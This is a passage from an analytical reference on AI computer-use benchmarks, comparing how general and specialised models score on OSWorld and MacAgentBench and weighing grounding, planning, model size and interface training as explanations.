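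Claude's 39.2% may also understate how well it can use a screen. Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini all received the same prompt, which asked for pyautogui code, and a model trained with different commands could do worse here than in its usual harness. On the parts of multi-application tasks that involve changing system settings, Claude and Gemini both scored exactly 0%, while GPT-5.4 scored 90% and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-32B scored 55%. A specific obstacle in the setup is a more likely explanation for this pattern than general weakness with interfaces.

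GPT-5.4's result, too, may measure more than clicking. The shared prompt allows several lines of Python in one step and includes the computer's password, so a model could open Terminal and type commands. GPT-5.4 averaged 13.2 steps per task, compared with 27.1 for Claude. It may have been more accurate or done more in each step, perhaps partly through commands. If it was already using commands, that would help explain why OpenClaw's tools added only 2.3 points to its score.

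### Skills that may carry over

One argument that coding and computer use share skills is that the work is similar. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes command-line and screen-based agents as running the same loop, in which the agent observes the computer's state, chooses an action and looks at the effect. A coding agent follows this loop when it changes a program, runs the tests and reads the error message. Practice with it would also help on a desktop, where an agent may have to notice that a file didn't save and try again.

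But a command returns text and an exit code, a number that indicates whether it succeeded, while after a click the agent gets another screenshot and must work out whether anything went wrong. A model that has learned to react to clear error messages may still overlook a greyed-out button. Command-line actions are also much harder to reverse, according to *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, so the right amount of caution may differ between the two settings.

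Researchers could test whether scripts explain the correlation by comparing models' coding scores with their success on only the tasks that need the graphical interface. Epoch AI puts about 55% of OSWorld tasks in this group, and Fu and colleagues label 124 MacAgentBench tasks as purely graphical. If the correlation disappeared on these tasks, scripts would be the likely explanation for it on the full benchmarks. Any correlation that remained would have to come from shared skills, general capability or developers who train for both.

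### Developers who train for both

It is harder to tell whether coding and computer-use scores rise together because the tasks require the same skills or because companies train models for both. A company that wants to sell an office agent has a reason to train its models to code and to use interfaces, and they would then improve at both even if neither kind of training helped the other. This could also explain why OSWorld and a test of office work both have large weights on the same component in Epoch AI's factor analysis.

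Training a model mainly to operate interfaces evidently doesn't teach it to use other tools. MacAgentBench includes eight specialised interface models, which Fu and colleagues ran only with screenshots because the models could not reliably produce the commands that AgentS3 and OpenClaw require. OpenCUA-32B, one of the eight, solved 18.8% of the tasks that way, close to the 21.3% of Qwen3-VL-32B, a general model of about the same size. But Qwen3-VL-32B can also work in OpenClaw, where it reaches 33.7%.

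This is evidence against a strong version of the shared-skills explanation, but only in one direction. Coding practice might still help with interfaces, and training may have removed the specialised models' ability to follow unfamiliar formats. The training experiment described earlier could settle the question if it used code in place of mathematics or science.

### Correlating coding scores with OSWorld scores

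The table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled has columns for OSWorld and two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro (731 problems from real software projects) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work at the command line). A high correlation between OSWorld and either coding benchmark would be hard to interpret, because coding scores follow other abilities too. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that SWE-bench Verified correlates strongly with two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH-500, and that versions of Terminal-Bench show a similar but noisier pattern. Showing a special link between coding and computer use would require OSWorld to correlate more closely with coding than with mathematics in the same group of models.

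A comparison based on Yutori's narrower table of OSWorld-Verified results would also lack many of the strongest coding models. The table includes none of the five models that Zeng and Papailiopoulos list as highest on their general component: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

MacAgentBench offers a cleaner comparison, although OpenClaw scores measure more than coding. Across the eight general models, the rank correlation between the screenshot scores and the OpenClaw scores is 0.92 (this and the following correlations were calculated for this reference). Among the top three models, it is −0.5. The overall correlation is high mostly because strong and weak models score far apart, as in the earlier examples of restricted range.

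This calculation excludes the eight specialised models because they have no OpenClaw scores. If all of them scored zero there, as the two InternVL models did, the correlation would fall from 0.92 to 0.80. Excluding them makes the two abilities look more closely connected than they are, because these models have one ability without the other.

### Coding models that cannot see

Comparisons with coding benchmarks have the same bias, because they leave out language models that process only text. These models can take a coding test, but they can't work from screenshots, so they have no score for screenshot-based computer use.

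Suppose that ten models have coding scores, and that the eight with vision rank in the same order on OSWorld as they do in coding. The rank correlation among those eight is 1. The two models without vision are second and fourth at coding. If we count them as tied for last place at operating a computer from screenshots, the rank correlation for all ten falls to 0.32.

Leaving models out biases the correlation upward only if the missing models are good at coding. Text-only models that are poor at coding would score near the bottom on both measures, so including them could raise the correlation. Models with vision can also be missing from a table. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, are absent from Yutori's narrower table, but both worked from screenshots in MacAgentBench.

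Whether to count text-only models depends on the question. They are irrelevant to a buyer choosing among models that can all read a screen. But they are the clearest counterexamples to the idea that coding ability is enough to make a model good at computer use, so leaving them out of the correlation assumes part of the answer when testing that idea.

The disadvantage of text-only models also depends on the harness. A text-only model can work from an accessibility tree or through a terminal that returns text. *CUAWright* makes terminal commands the model's primary action and uses the graphical interface as a fallback. It cites *Terminal Agents Suffice*, in which Bechard and colleagues found that an agent with only a terminal and a file system could outperform clicking agents on business platforms by writing code for the platforms' APIs. A strong coding model could do well on such work without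 seeing the screen.

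## Strong general models that did poorly on interface tasks

A model that can read a screenshot may still be unable to act on it. The clearest case is OpenAI's o3, whose ECI of 147.1 was a record when it came out in April 2025. OpenAI (2025), in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, credited both models with strong visual perception. But in XLANG Lab's tests, o3 solved fewer OSWorld-Verified tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at every step budget. It also lost to computer-use-preview, a specialised model that OpenAI had built on the older and much weaker GPT-4o. Yutori lists these success rates:

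| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| computer-use-preview | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |

The 9.1% is even worse than it looks, because an agent that declared every task impossible would be right about 8% of the time.

Extra steps helped o3 more than the other two models. Its score rose by 14 points between 15 and 100 steps and was still climbing at the end, while the others gained nothing after 50. This suggests that o3's approach was often roughly right but that it needed many attempts to carry it out.

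### Why one weak skill can ruin a task

An agent has to choose the right action at every step, and if that action is a click, it also has to hit the right place. Suppose a task takes ten clicks and a single miss ends the attempt. An agent that hits its target 90% of the time finishes 0.90¹⁰ = 35% of such tasks, while one that hits it 99% of the time finishes 0.99¹⁰ = 90%. Most OSWorld tasks need fewer than ten steps, according to Epoch AI, so the gap between the two agents would typically be smaller. With five clicks, they would finish 59% and 95% of tasks.

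Planning errors compound in the same way. If *p* is the chance of choosing the right action at a step and *c* is the chance of carrying it out correctly, the chance of getting all ten steps of a task right is (p × c)¹⁰.

| Right action chosen | Right place clicked | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 32% |
| 100% | 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 82% |

For the agent in the first row, perfect planning would add only 3 points, but better clicking would add 50. A developer could therefore greatly improve a model's reasoning and barely change its computer-use score.

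Real agents can often try again. If an agent notices every miss and gets one more attempt at each click, its accuracy per click rises from 90% to 99%, and it finishes 90% of the ten-click tasks with about one extra step per task. This assumes that a miss does no harm and that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. But a stray click may close a window, and a model that misjudges positions may miss the same small icon every time.

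Models of that period differed widely in how well they could click. *GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025) lists accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, the test of grounding in professional software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 27.7%, and Operator, the product in which OpenAI first offered its computer-using model, scored 36.6%. GPT-4o hit 1.3% of the text targets and none of the icons. The paper gives no figure for o3, so the evidence about its clicking is indirect.

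### The Jedi experiment

Letting another model do the clicking can show whether clicking holds a model back. XLANG Lab tested o3 paired with Jedi-7B, a 7-billion-parameter grounding model. The pair solved 51.0% of OSWorld-Verified tasks with 100 steps, more than twice as many as o3 alone. It solved 42.4% with only 15 steps, so o3 no longer needed a long series of attempts.

If every task took ten steps and any mistake meant failure, a score of 23.0% would correspond to getting 86% of steps right, and a score of 51.0% to getting 93.5% right. A fairly modest improvement at each step could therefore double the score.

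In *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe how they made Jedi. They assembled 4 million training examples, each with a screenshot, a question about it and the right answer. They collected icons from code repositories and websites and extracted others from desktop programs. For sliders, menus and similar components, they had language models write variations of standard interface code, then displayed the results and recorded each element's exact position. They took whole-screen layouts from design templates and screenshots of real applications. They then trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision model from Alibaba, on these examples. Training the 7-billion-parameter version took about 30 hours on 64 H100 chips.

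OSWorld-G tests clicking separately from planning, using 564 instructions for screenshots from earlier OSWorld runs. A click counts as correct if it falls inside a box that annotators drew around the target. Training raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 31.4% to 54.1%, compared with 40.6% for Operator and 45.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trained model, Jedi-7B, was best at finding elements by their text (65.9%) and worse at precise work, such as placing the cursor between two characters (46.9%).

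Some of these errors came from a lack of knowledge about software. Xie, Deng and colleagues rewrote the instructions to describe what the target looks like. "Open the filter function for search settings", for example, became an instruction to click the button with a funnel icon to the right of the search settings bar. Jedi-7B's accuracy rose to 63.8% and Operator's to 57.8%, according to the figures that Savarese and colleagues list. This helps explain why a small grounding model works well with a strong general one, which can supply the knowledge that filters usually have a funnel icon.

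The final test was on complete tasks. At each step, GPT-4o, the planner, described the next action in words, and Jedi turned the description into a command. Xie, Deng and colleagues deliberately added no other specialised components. GPT-4o alone had solved 5.0% of the original OSWorld. With Jedi-7B it solved 22.7% in 15 steps and 27.0% in 100, averaged over four runs. On WindowsAgentArena, a benchmark of Windows tasks, its score rose from 9.4% to 33.7%.

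Together with the results for o3, this allows a rough comparison of planning and grounding:

| Planner | Without Jedi | With Jedi-7B, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 27.0% |
| o3 | 23.0% | 51.0% |

Adding Jedi raised the score by 22 points for GPT-4o and 28 for o3. Replacing GPT-4o with o3 raised it by 18 points without Jedi and 24 with it. General capability therefore seems to have mattered about as much as grounding, even though o3 scored poorly on its own. XLANG Lab similarly sees the left-hand column as a sign that better general training can improve computer use even when developers aren't aiming for that.

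The effect of the planner may be several points smaller than it appears in the table, because the GPT-4o results come from the original OSWorld and the o3 results from its revision, OSWorld-Verified. One framework built on o3 scored 45.2% on the original and 53.1% on the revision. Jedi may also have had an advantage on this benchmark because its training data included screenshots from earlier agents' runs on OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena. It might help less with unfamiliar software.

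### What the frameworks added besides grounding

Two other frameworks raised o3's score even further, but they also gave it more kinds of help.

| System | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| o3 with Jedi-7B | 42.4% | 50.6% | 51.0% |
| o3 with GTA1-7B | – | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| o3 in Agent S2.5 | 39.0% | 54.2% | 56.0% |

GTA1 combines a grounding model with a method for choosing actions. At each step, a planner proposes several actions and a judge, which can be the same model, picks the best one. Savarese and colleagues found that choosing among eight proposals per step, instead of making only one, raised the score of o3 with GTA1's grounding model from 43.4% to 45.2% on the original OSWorld with 100 steps. The leaderboard entry for GTA1 also allows coding actions.

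Agent S2.5, from the company Simular, is the successor to Agent S2. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) divides Agent S2's work into retrieving relevant information, planning, grounding, acting, taking screenshots and reflecting on the result. If Agent S2.5 works similarly, some of o3's improvement could come from retrieved information or from noticing mistakes.

The Jedi entry uses neither coding actions nor the accessibility tree, so it comes closest to isolating the effect of grounding. But o3 also had a different prompt and described its targets in words, which may suit a language model better than writing coordinates. A fairer baseline would keep the Jedi harness and have o3 itself turn each description into coordinates. Grounding looks like the main cause of the 28-point gain, but its exact share is unknown without that test.

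Savarese and colleagues varied the planner and the grounding model within one framework. Their larger grounding model, GTA1-32B, has an accuracy of 63.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 50.1% for GTA1-7B. The table gives scores on OSWorld-Verified with 100 steps.

| Grounding model | Planner: o3 | Planner: GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 53.1% | 61.0% |
| GTA1-32B | 55.4% | 63.4% |

The better grounding model added just over 2 points with either planner, while using GPT-5 instead of o3 as the planner added about 8 points with either grounding model. Once an agent clicks reasonably well, planning seems to limit its score more than clicking accuracy does. On WindowsAgentArena, however, GPT-5 beat o3 by only 1.3 points with the smaller grounding model and lost by 0.6 with the larger one, so how much a stronger planner helps may depend on the tasks.

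### What interface training did for OpenAI's models

Developers can also train the general model itself to use an interface. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes the first Operator model as combining GPT-4o's vision with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI reported that this model solved 38.1% of OSWorld's tasks. Its counterpart for outside developers, computer-use-preview, reached about 31% in XLANG Lab's tests, still six times GPT-4o's score.

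Different test conditions may explain the gap between the two figures. OpenAI allowed 200 steps, used the original tasks and changed the desktop slightly. According to OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025), moving the dock, the strip of program icons, from the left side of the screen to the right improved the model's performance, though this change would hardly matter to a person.

In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o version of Operator with one based on o3. The new version scored 42.9% on OSWorld with 200 steps, about 5 points more than the old one. o3 scored higher than GPT-4o when both had interface training and when neither did, but lower when only GPT-4o had it. This pattern is consistent with general capability and interface training each contributing to the score.

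How much training o3 needed is less clear. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Operator agent gets o3 upgrade for more precise browser control* reports that OpenAI trained the new version specifically to operate interfaces. But in its safety document for that version, OpenAI (2025) calls the additional training "minimal" and mentions only data on safety and on following company policies. "Minimal" may be relative, since OpenAI used the word when arguing that the original o3's safety assessments still applied. If the extra training was small, o3 may already have had much of the skill, and XLANG Lab's setup may have failed to bring it out.

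### From GPT-4V to GPT-5.4

Models older than o3 had the same weakness. In 2024, Xie and colleagues tested agents built on models such as GPT-4V, Gemini and Claude 3 Opus. The agents solved at most 12.24% of OSWorld's tasks, and at most 6.57% of those that required several applications. They had trouble with grounding, which means turning a screenshot into exact coordinates, but they also repeated actions, made mistakes when unexpected windows appeared and had little knowledge of how particular programs work.

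OpenAI's next general model, GPT-4o, scored 5.0% and did not close the gap. The company's general models caught up much later. GPT-5.2 scored 47.3% on OSWorld-Verified, and GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 75.0%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* calls it the company's first general-purpose model with native computer use, meaning the ability is part of the main model.

OpenAI says the improvement builds on better general visual perception, but its figures only partly support this. On MMMU-Pro, a test of understanding and reasoning about images, GPT-5.4 scored 81.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 79.5%, a gain of less than 2 points, compared with almost 28 on OSWorld-Verified. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, the gain was 0.4 points. The improvement may instead be specific to working from screenshots. On WebArena-Verified, where the models could also read the structure of each web page, GPT-5.4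 scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.2 (67.3% to 65.4%).

Image resolution may explain some of the difference. OpenAI first reported 64.7% on OSWorld-Verified for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model released between the two. It later raised the figure to 74.0% with a setting that keeps screenshots at their original size. The model hadn't changed, but small buttons and labels presumably became easier to see. OpenAI did not report a new score for GPT-5.2 with this setting, so part of the 28-point gain may come from sharper images. Low resolution could also partly explain o3's poor result if its harness shrank the screenshots.

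### Qwen2.5-VL-72B

Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger version of the model behind Jedi, failed for a different reason. It solved 5.0% of OSWorld-Verified tasks with 100 steps, less than it would have scored by declaring every task impossible. Yet it was good at finding things on the screen. Savarese and colleagues list its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro as 53.3%, nearly twice that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved seven times as many OSWorld tasks.

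Accurate clicking is therefore not enough. A model may find any button that someone names and still not know which one to press next, or lose track of the task after several steps. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 4.4% with 15 steps and barely improved with more. The harness could also have caused the low scores by misreading the model's coordinates, which would make even perfect clicks land in the wrong place.

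Alibaba's later general models did much better. In October 2025, qwen3-vl-flash scored 41.6% with 100 steps, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4. The scores alone don't show whether the improvement came from interface training, better general training or both.

### Google's separate computer-use model

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's strongest general model in mid-2025, could do useful desktop work with the help of the Agent S2 framework, solving 45.8% of OSWorld-Verified tasks with 50 steps. But in October 2025 Google released a separate model for operating user interfaces. The *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) describes it as Gemini 2.5 Pro with further training to improve this ability.

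Google's decision to release a separate model suggests that it did not consider the general model good enough at this work, although it may also have had commercial or safety reasons. Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* says that the company had optimised the model mainly for web browsers and not yet for controlling a desktop, so a comparison on OSWorld would be a poor test of what the extra training achieved.

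According to Quiros's *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*, Google later built computer use, previously available only in the standalone model, into the main Flash model as a tool. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports an OSWorld score of 78.4 for this model, compared with 65.1 for Gemini 3 Flash and 76.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, two general models released before Google built in the tool. Google's general models had evidently become good at desktop tasks before the company made computer use a standard feature.

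## Small models trained on interfaces, and the effect of size

Interface training can also put a small model ahead of much larger ones. Holo3-35B-A3B, a specialised model from the computer-use agent developer H Company, uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time. In April 2026, it scored 80.4% on OSWorld-Verified with 100 steps, compared with 72.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 73.1% for Kimi K2.6. No earlier entry in Yutori's copy of the verified results scored higher, even among frameworks that can run code.

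On the line fitted earlier to twelve general models, Holo3's score of 80.4% corresponds to an ECI of about 157. That would put Holo3 above Muse Spark 1.1 in general capability, which is hard to believe of such a small model. Even if Holo3 matched Kimi K2.5's ECI of 148.2, which is probably generous, the line would predict a score of 59.3%, leaving a residual of +21 points.

Its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 is less certain than the leaderboard suggests. The 80.4% is an average of two runs with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and H Company's own figure is 77.8%. Sonnet 4.6's score rose to 78.5% with Anthropic's revised harness, so the general model is slightly ahead on the developers' own figures. Even a tie would be a large exception to the idea that computer use follows general capability.

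Before Holo3, specialised models usually trailed the best general model. In October 2025, ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 scored 53.1% and Mininglamp Technology's DeepMiner-Mano-72B scored 53.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% with the same 100 steps. With 50 steps, Sonnet 4.5 scored 58.1%, slightly more than Meituan's EvoCUA (56.7% in January 2026) and Alibaba's GUI-Owl-1.5 32B (55.4% in March). All four specialised models still scored far higher than o3.

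### How H Company made Holo3

The "3 billion" counts only the parameters Holo3 uses for each token. Holo3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many parallel blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. This reduces the compute needed to run it, but it still has 35 billion parameters in which to store what it has learned. The larger number may be more relevant to its knowledge of how programs work.

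H Company's release post, *Holo3* (2026), describes training the model on example sessions and then with reinforcement learning. Some of the training took place in artificial companies, for which coding agents built business websites from scratch to match a specification, then wrote tasks and scripts to check whether an agent had completed them. H Company credits this training for Holo3 succeeding more often than much larger models with "the same localization and grounding quality". If that is right, Holo3 gained more from choosing better actions than from clicking more accurately.

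According to H Company's model card, Holo3 was built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a general model from Alibaba. That base model was probably much better at computer use than the Qwen2.5-VL models, because Alibaba's general models had improved a great deal by late 2025. Holo3's score of 80.4% therefore partly reflects whatever computer-use skill the base model already had.

### Imitation, then reinforcement learning

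Training by imitation starts with recordings of people using computers. For OpenCUA, an openly published family of interface models, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, *OpenCUA*) had annotators install a program on their own computers to record the screen, mouse and keyboard. The dataset has 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, a version of Linux, with an average of 18.6 steps each.

A raw recording contains thousands of small mouse movements and key presses, so the researchers merged these into actions such as a click or a typed sentence. They paired each action with a screenshot from just before it. For clicks, the screenshot had to come from before the mouse started moving, because a pointer already resting on the right button would give the answer away. Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded actions more likely, by raising the sum of

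log P(aᵢ | I, s₀, a₀, …, sᵢ),

where *I* is the instruction, *s* stands for the screenshots and *a* for the actions.

Recordings of competent people rarely show the screens that follow a wrong click, so a model trained to imitate them sees few examples of how to recover from one. Wang and colleagues therefore kept recordings that contained mistakes and used another model to flag the wrong steps and write reasoning about them. The OpenCUA models did not learn to imitate those steps, but the reasoning gave them examples of noticing and correcting errors.

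In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own repeated attempts at a task, and a script checks each result. One common version scores a success as 1 and a failure as 0, then subtracts the average score across the attempts. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

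If all eight attempts fail, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing. This is one reason developers usually start with imitation. One of the small OpenCUA models, built on Qwen2-VL-7B, solved 18.4% of OSWorld tasks on a single attempt with 50 steps, but 39.2% at least once in 16 attempts. On the tasks it solved at least once, it therefore succeeded slightly less than half the time. Reinforcement learning could make those successes more reliable, but the model would learn little from the other 61% of tasks.

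### Training compared with size

OpenCUA allows a comparison of models before and after interface training. Wang and colleagues built OpenCUA-32B and OpenCUA-72B from the Qwen2.5-VL models of the same sizes, and OpenCUA-A3B from Kimi-VL-A3B, a Moonshot AI model with 3 billion active parameters. The table lists these before-and-after pairs alongside pairs that differ in size, with all scores from OSWorld-Verified.

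| What changes | Models compared | Step budget | Scores | Gain in points | Same recipe at both sizes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-32B → OpenCUA-32B | 15 | 3.0% → 29.7% | 26.7 | – |
| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-32B → OpenCUA-32B | 100 | 3.9% → 34.8% | 30.9 | – |
| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-72B → OpenCUA-72B | 15 | 4.4% → 39.0% | 34.6 | – |
| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-72B → OpenCUA-72B | 100 | 5.0% → 45.0% | 40.0 | – |
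| Training | Kimi-VL-A3B → OpenCUA-A3B | 100 | 10.3% → 17.7% | 7.4 | – |
| Size | Qwen2.5-VL 32B → 72B | 100 | 3.9% → 5.0% | 1.1 | Unclear |
| Size | OpenCUA 7B → 32B | 100 | 26.6% → 34.8% | 8.2 | No |
| Size | OpenCUA 32B → 72B | 100 | 34.8% → 45.0% | 10.2 | No |
| Size | DeepMiner-Mano 7B → 72B | 100 | 40.1% → 53.9% | 13.8 | Unclear |
| Size | EvoCUA 8B → larger version | 50 | 46.1% → 56.7% | 10.6 | Unclear |

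In tests allowing 100 steps per task, OpenCUA's training added 31 points to the 32-billion-parameter model's score and 40 to the 72-billion-parameter model's. On the line fitted to general models, a gain of 40 points corresponds to about 17 ECI points, nearly the distance between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 5. The training is very unlikely to have raised general capability by that much, so computer-use scores can rise substantially without a matching rise in general capability.

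This is close to one arm of the experiment proposed earlier, in which one copy of a model is trained on interfaces and another only on mathematics or science. But general material, such as mathematical reasoning and questions about images, made up about a third of the second training stage for OpenCUA-32B and 60% of all the training for OpenCUA-7B. Without a copy trained only on the general material, it is impossible to tell exactly how much of the gain came from interface training.

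The gain also seems to depend on the amount of training. OpenCUA-A3B improved by only 7 points and was trained on about 20 billion tokens, compared with 266 billion for OpenCUA-72B.

### What the training improved

The results for o3 and Jedi suggested that bad clicking can ruin a strong model's score. For the Qwen models, clicking was a smaller part of the problem. The next table shows Qwen2.5-VL-32B's results before and after it became OpenCUA-32B. AgentNetBench, which Wang and colleagues made from tasks they held back from training, checks single actions against a set of acceptable answers.

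| Ability | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | OSWorld-G | 46.5% | 59.6% |
| Grounding in professional software | ScreenSpot-Pro | 39.4% | 55.3% |
| Getting one action right | AgentNetBench | 64.8% | 79.1% |
| Finishing whole tasks | OSWorld-Verified, 100 steps | 3.9% | 34.8% |

Grounding and single actions improved by 13 to 16 points, while the success rate on whole tasks rose almost ninefold. Gains on single actions can compound into a rise this large. If a task required ten correct actions in a row, an agent that was right 64.8% of the time would finish 1.3% of tasks, and one right 79.1% of the time would finish 9.6%, about seven times as many. The real scores are higher, probably because agents can correct some errors and many tasks need fewer steps.

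The larger model fits this explanation too. Its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose only 7.5 points, from 53.3% (as listed by Savarese and colleagues) to 60.8%, while its score on OSWorld-Verified rose 40 points. OpenCUA-A3B was only 2 points better than the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-32B at grounding on OSWorld-G, yet it solved more than four times as many OSWorld-Verified tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that grounding is necessary, but that whether an agent finishes its tasks ultimately depends on planning and reflection.

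Some of the gain may come from learning the right command format. The base models got about two thirds of single actions right, so their success rates of 4% or 5% on whole tasks look suspiciously low. Perhaps they often wrote commands in a form that the OSWorld harness could not use. Training on thousands of sessions in the right format would fix that without making a model much better at using software.

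### Learning from stronger general models

A model trained directly on 27,000 recorded sessions solved only 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. Wang and colleagues added written reasoning to each step to recall earlier steps, check whether the last action worked and plan the next one. A model trained on the same number of sessions with this reasoning solved 18.5%.

Wang and colleagues generated this reasoning with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model that solved 35.6% of OSWorld-Verified by itself. For OpenCUA-72B, they also used 8,000 sessions in which o3 worked on an Ubuntu machine, with Jedi doing the clicking. OpenCUA-72B scored 45.0% on the benchmark, fairly close to the 51.0% that o3 and Jedi scored together.

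OpenCUA therefore shows that a model can become good at computer use without much general capability of its own. But larger general models could already plan such tasks, and training passed on part of that ability. This may partly explain why specialised models tended to trail the best general ones. Holo3's training also included many synthetic sessions, which may have come from stronger models.

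### How much size matters

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored only 1 point higher than the 32-billion-parameter one before OpenCUA's training, but 10 points higher afterwards. The larger model may already have had more useful knowledge of software but been unable to apply it until it learned to act through the interface.

The two models also differed in their training, though. OpenCUA-72B's first training stage was about seven times as long as OpenCUA-32B's, and only the larger model was trained on o3's sessions. The effect of size alone is therefore probably less than 10 points.

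The comparison between OpenCUA-7B and OpenCUA-32B is more convincing, because the larger model scored 8 points higher even though it was trained on less data. It was trained on about 95 billion tokens, while the smaller model was trained on 200 billion, about 80 billion of them related to interfaces. The order of the training material also differed, so the comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of size.

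The leaderboard does not list training recipes, which makes the other two families harder to judge. The two EvoCUA models have the same version date, 5 January 2026, so they may well share a recipe. The results for the two DeepMiner-Mano models are six weeks apart, long enough for the company to have changed its training.

Better training and base models can quickly make up for a model's smaller size. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 27.4% with 100 steps, about the same as the 27.1% scored by the older UI-TARS-72B-DPO, which has about ten times as many parameters. EvoCUA-8B scored 46.1% with 50 steps in January 2026, slightly more than the 44.9% that OpenCUA-72B had scored three months earlier.

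In the Holo3 family, size made almost no difference on OSWorld-Verified. H Company reports 78.9% for a version with 122 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, and 77.8% for the 35-billion-parameter version. The gap is still small on the logit scale that BenchPress uses to correct for scores flattening near the top. It is 0.06 on that scale, compared with 0.56 between the two DeepMiner-Mano models. The true effect of size could be larger, since the smaller Holo3's score varied by a few points between runs. The tasks may also be too short and familiar for the extra parameters to help.

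### Whether the small models are weak at everything else

People sometimes describe these models as good at interfaces but weak in general. H Company's main comparison for Holo3 can't confirm the general weakness, because it covers only computer use, web use and grounding. The best guide to Holo3's general ability is its base model, since interface training is unlikely to teach a model much chemistry and may make it forget some. A good general model from 2026 with 3 billion active parameters may also be stronger than its size suggests.

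General training seems to help with interface work. Wang and colleagues mixed general text and images into OpenCUA's training partly to preserve the models' ability to follow ordinary instructions. They found that this material also made the models better agents, even though it wasn't directly about graphical interfaces. This is some of the most direct evidence that improving a model's general abilities can improve its computer use, at least when it also gets interface training.

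The weakness of specialised models is clearer when the setting changes. The specialised models in MacAgentBench, for example, could not work in its larger harnesses, and H Company ran into a similar problem after customers started using Holo3. The company writes in *Holo3.1* (2026) that "strong performance in one setting does not necessarily transfer to another", and gives phones and unfamiliar harnesses as examples.

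Holo3.1 was meant to fix this. Its 35-billion-parameter version scored 79.3% on AndroidWorld, the phone benchmark, up from 67%. In the harness of H Company's own browser product, Holo3.1 did more than 25% better than Holo3. So Holo3 had been performing well below its potential there, despite already being near the top of the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard.

Holo3.1 may have lost some desktop skill as it gained breadth. H Company also made Holo3.1+, which it describes as combining the "generalization" of Holo3.1 with the "computer-use excellence" of Holo3. There would be little reason to combine them if Holo3.1 had kept all of Holo3's strengths. H Company reports that Holo3.1+ is markedly better than the ordinary Holo3.1 of the same size.

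### The charge of fitting to the benchmark

Because OSWorld's tasks and checking scripts are public, a developer could train a model on the test tasks, which would make its score nearly meaningless. The developer could also train it on thousands of new tasks that use the same programs and similar checks. The model would gain real skills, but its OSWorld score would exaggerate how well it handles other software.

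Wang and colleagues made sure none of their recorded tasks overlapped with OSWorld's. This rules out training on the test tasks themselves, but not on very similar ones. Models trained on Ubuntu recordings did better on OSWorld, which runs on Ubuntu, while models trained on Windows and Mac recordings did better on WindowsAgentArena. XLANG Lab, one of the groups behind OpenCUA, also maintains OSWorld, so OpenCUA's developers knew the benchmark unusually well.

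Their best reply is that recordings from other operating systems also raised the OSWorld score. A model trained on 7,000 Ubuntu sessions solved 9.8% of the tasks. Adding 3,000 more Ubuntu sessions and 17,000 from Windows and macOS raised this to 18.5%. If the model had only been learning what Ubuntu's programs look like, the Windows and Mac sessions should have added little. The extra Ubuntu sessions account for part of the increase, but probably not all of it.

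MacAgentBench provides an independent check on whether OpenCUA-32B was fitted too closely to OSWorld. Working from screenshots, OpenCUA-32B solved 18.8% of the MacAgentBench tasks, 88% as many as Qwen3-VL-32B. On OSWorld-Verified it scored 34.8%, which is 91% of the 38.1% that Wang and colleagues list for Qwen3-VL, a general model family. A model fitted closely to OSWorld should have fallen much further behind on the Mac. However, Wang and colleagues don't give the size of the Qwen3-VL model, Alibaba may have trained it on OSWorld-like tasks too, and OpenCUA's recordings included Mac sessions.

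Holo3's leaderboard entry confirms its high score but can't show that the skill transfers to other software. H Company addresses this with its own benchmark of 486 business tasks, some of which require several applications. In one, the agent reads equipment prices from a PDF, compares them with each employee's remaining budget, and emails everyone an approval or a rejection. The model card says that Holo3 "consistently outperforms" much larger competitors on this benchmark, but the release post claims a lead only on single-application tasks.

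This is weak evidence of transfer, because the same company designed the test and trained the model in similar artificial businesses. The 67% on AndroidWorld is stronger evidence, because using phone apps has little in common with OSWorld's desktop tasks. Some of that ability may come from the base model, though. H Company claims only that Holo3 "handles known interfaces well" and describes learning new business software as the next step.

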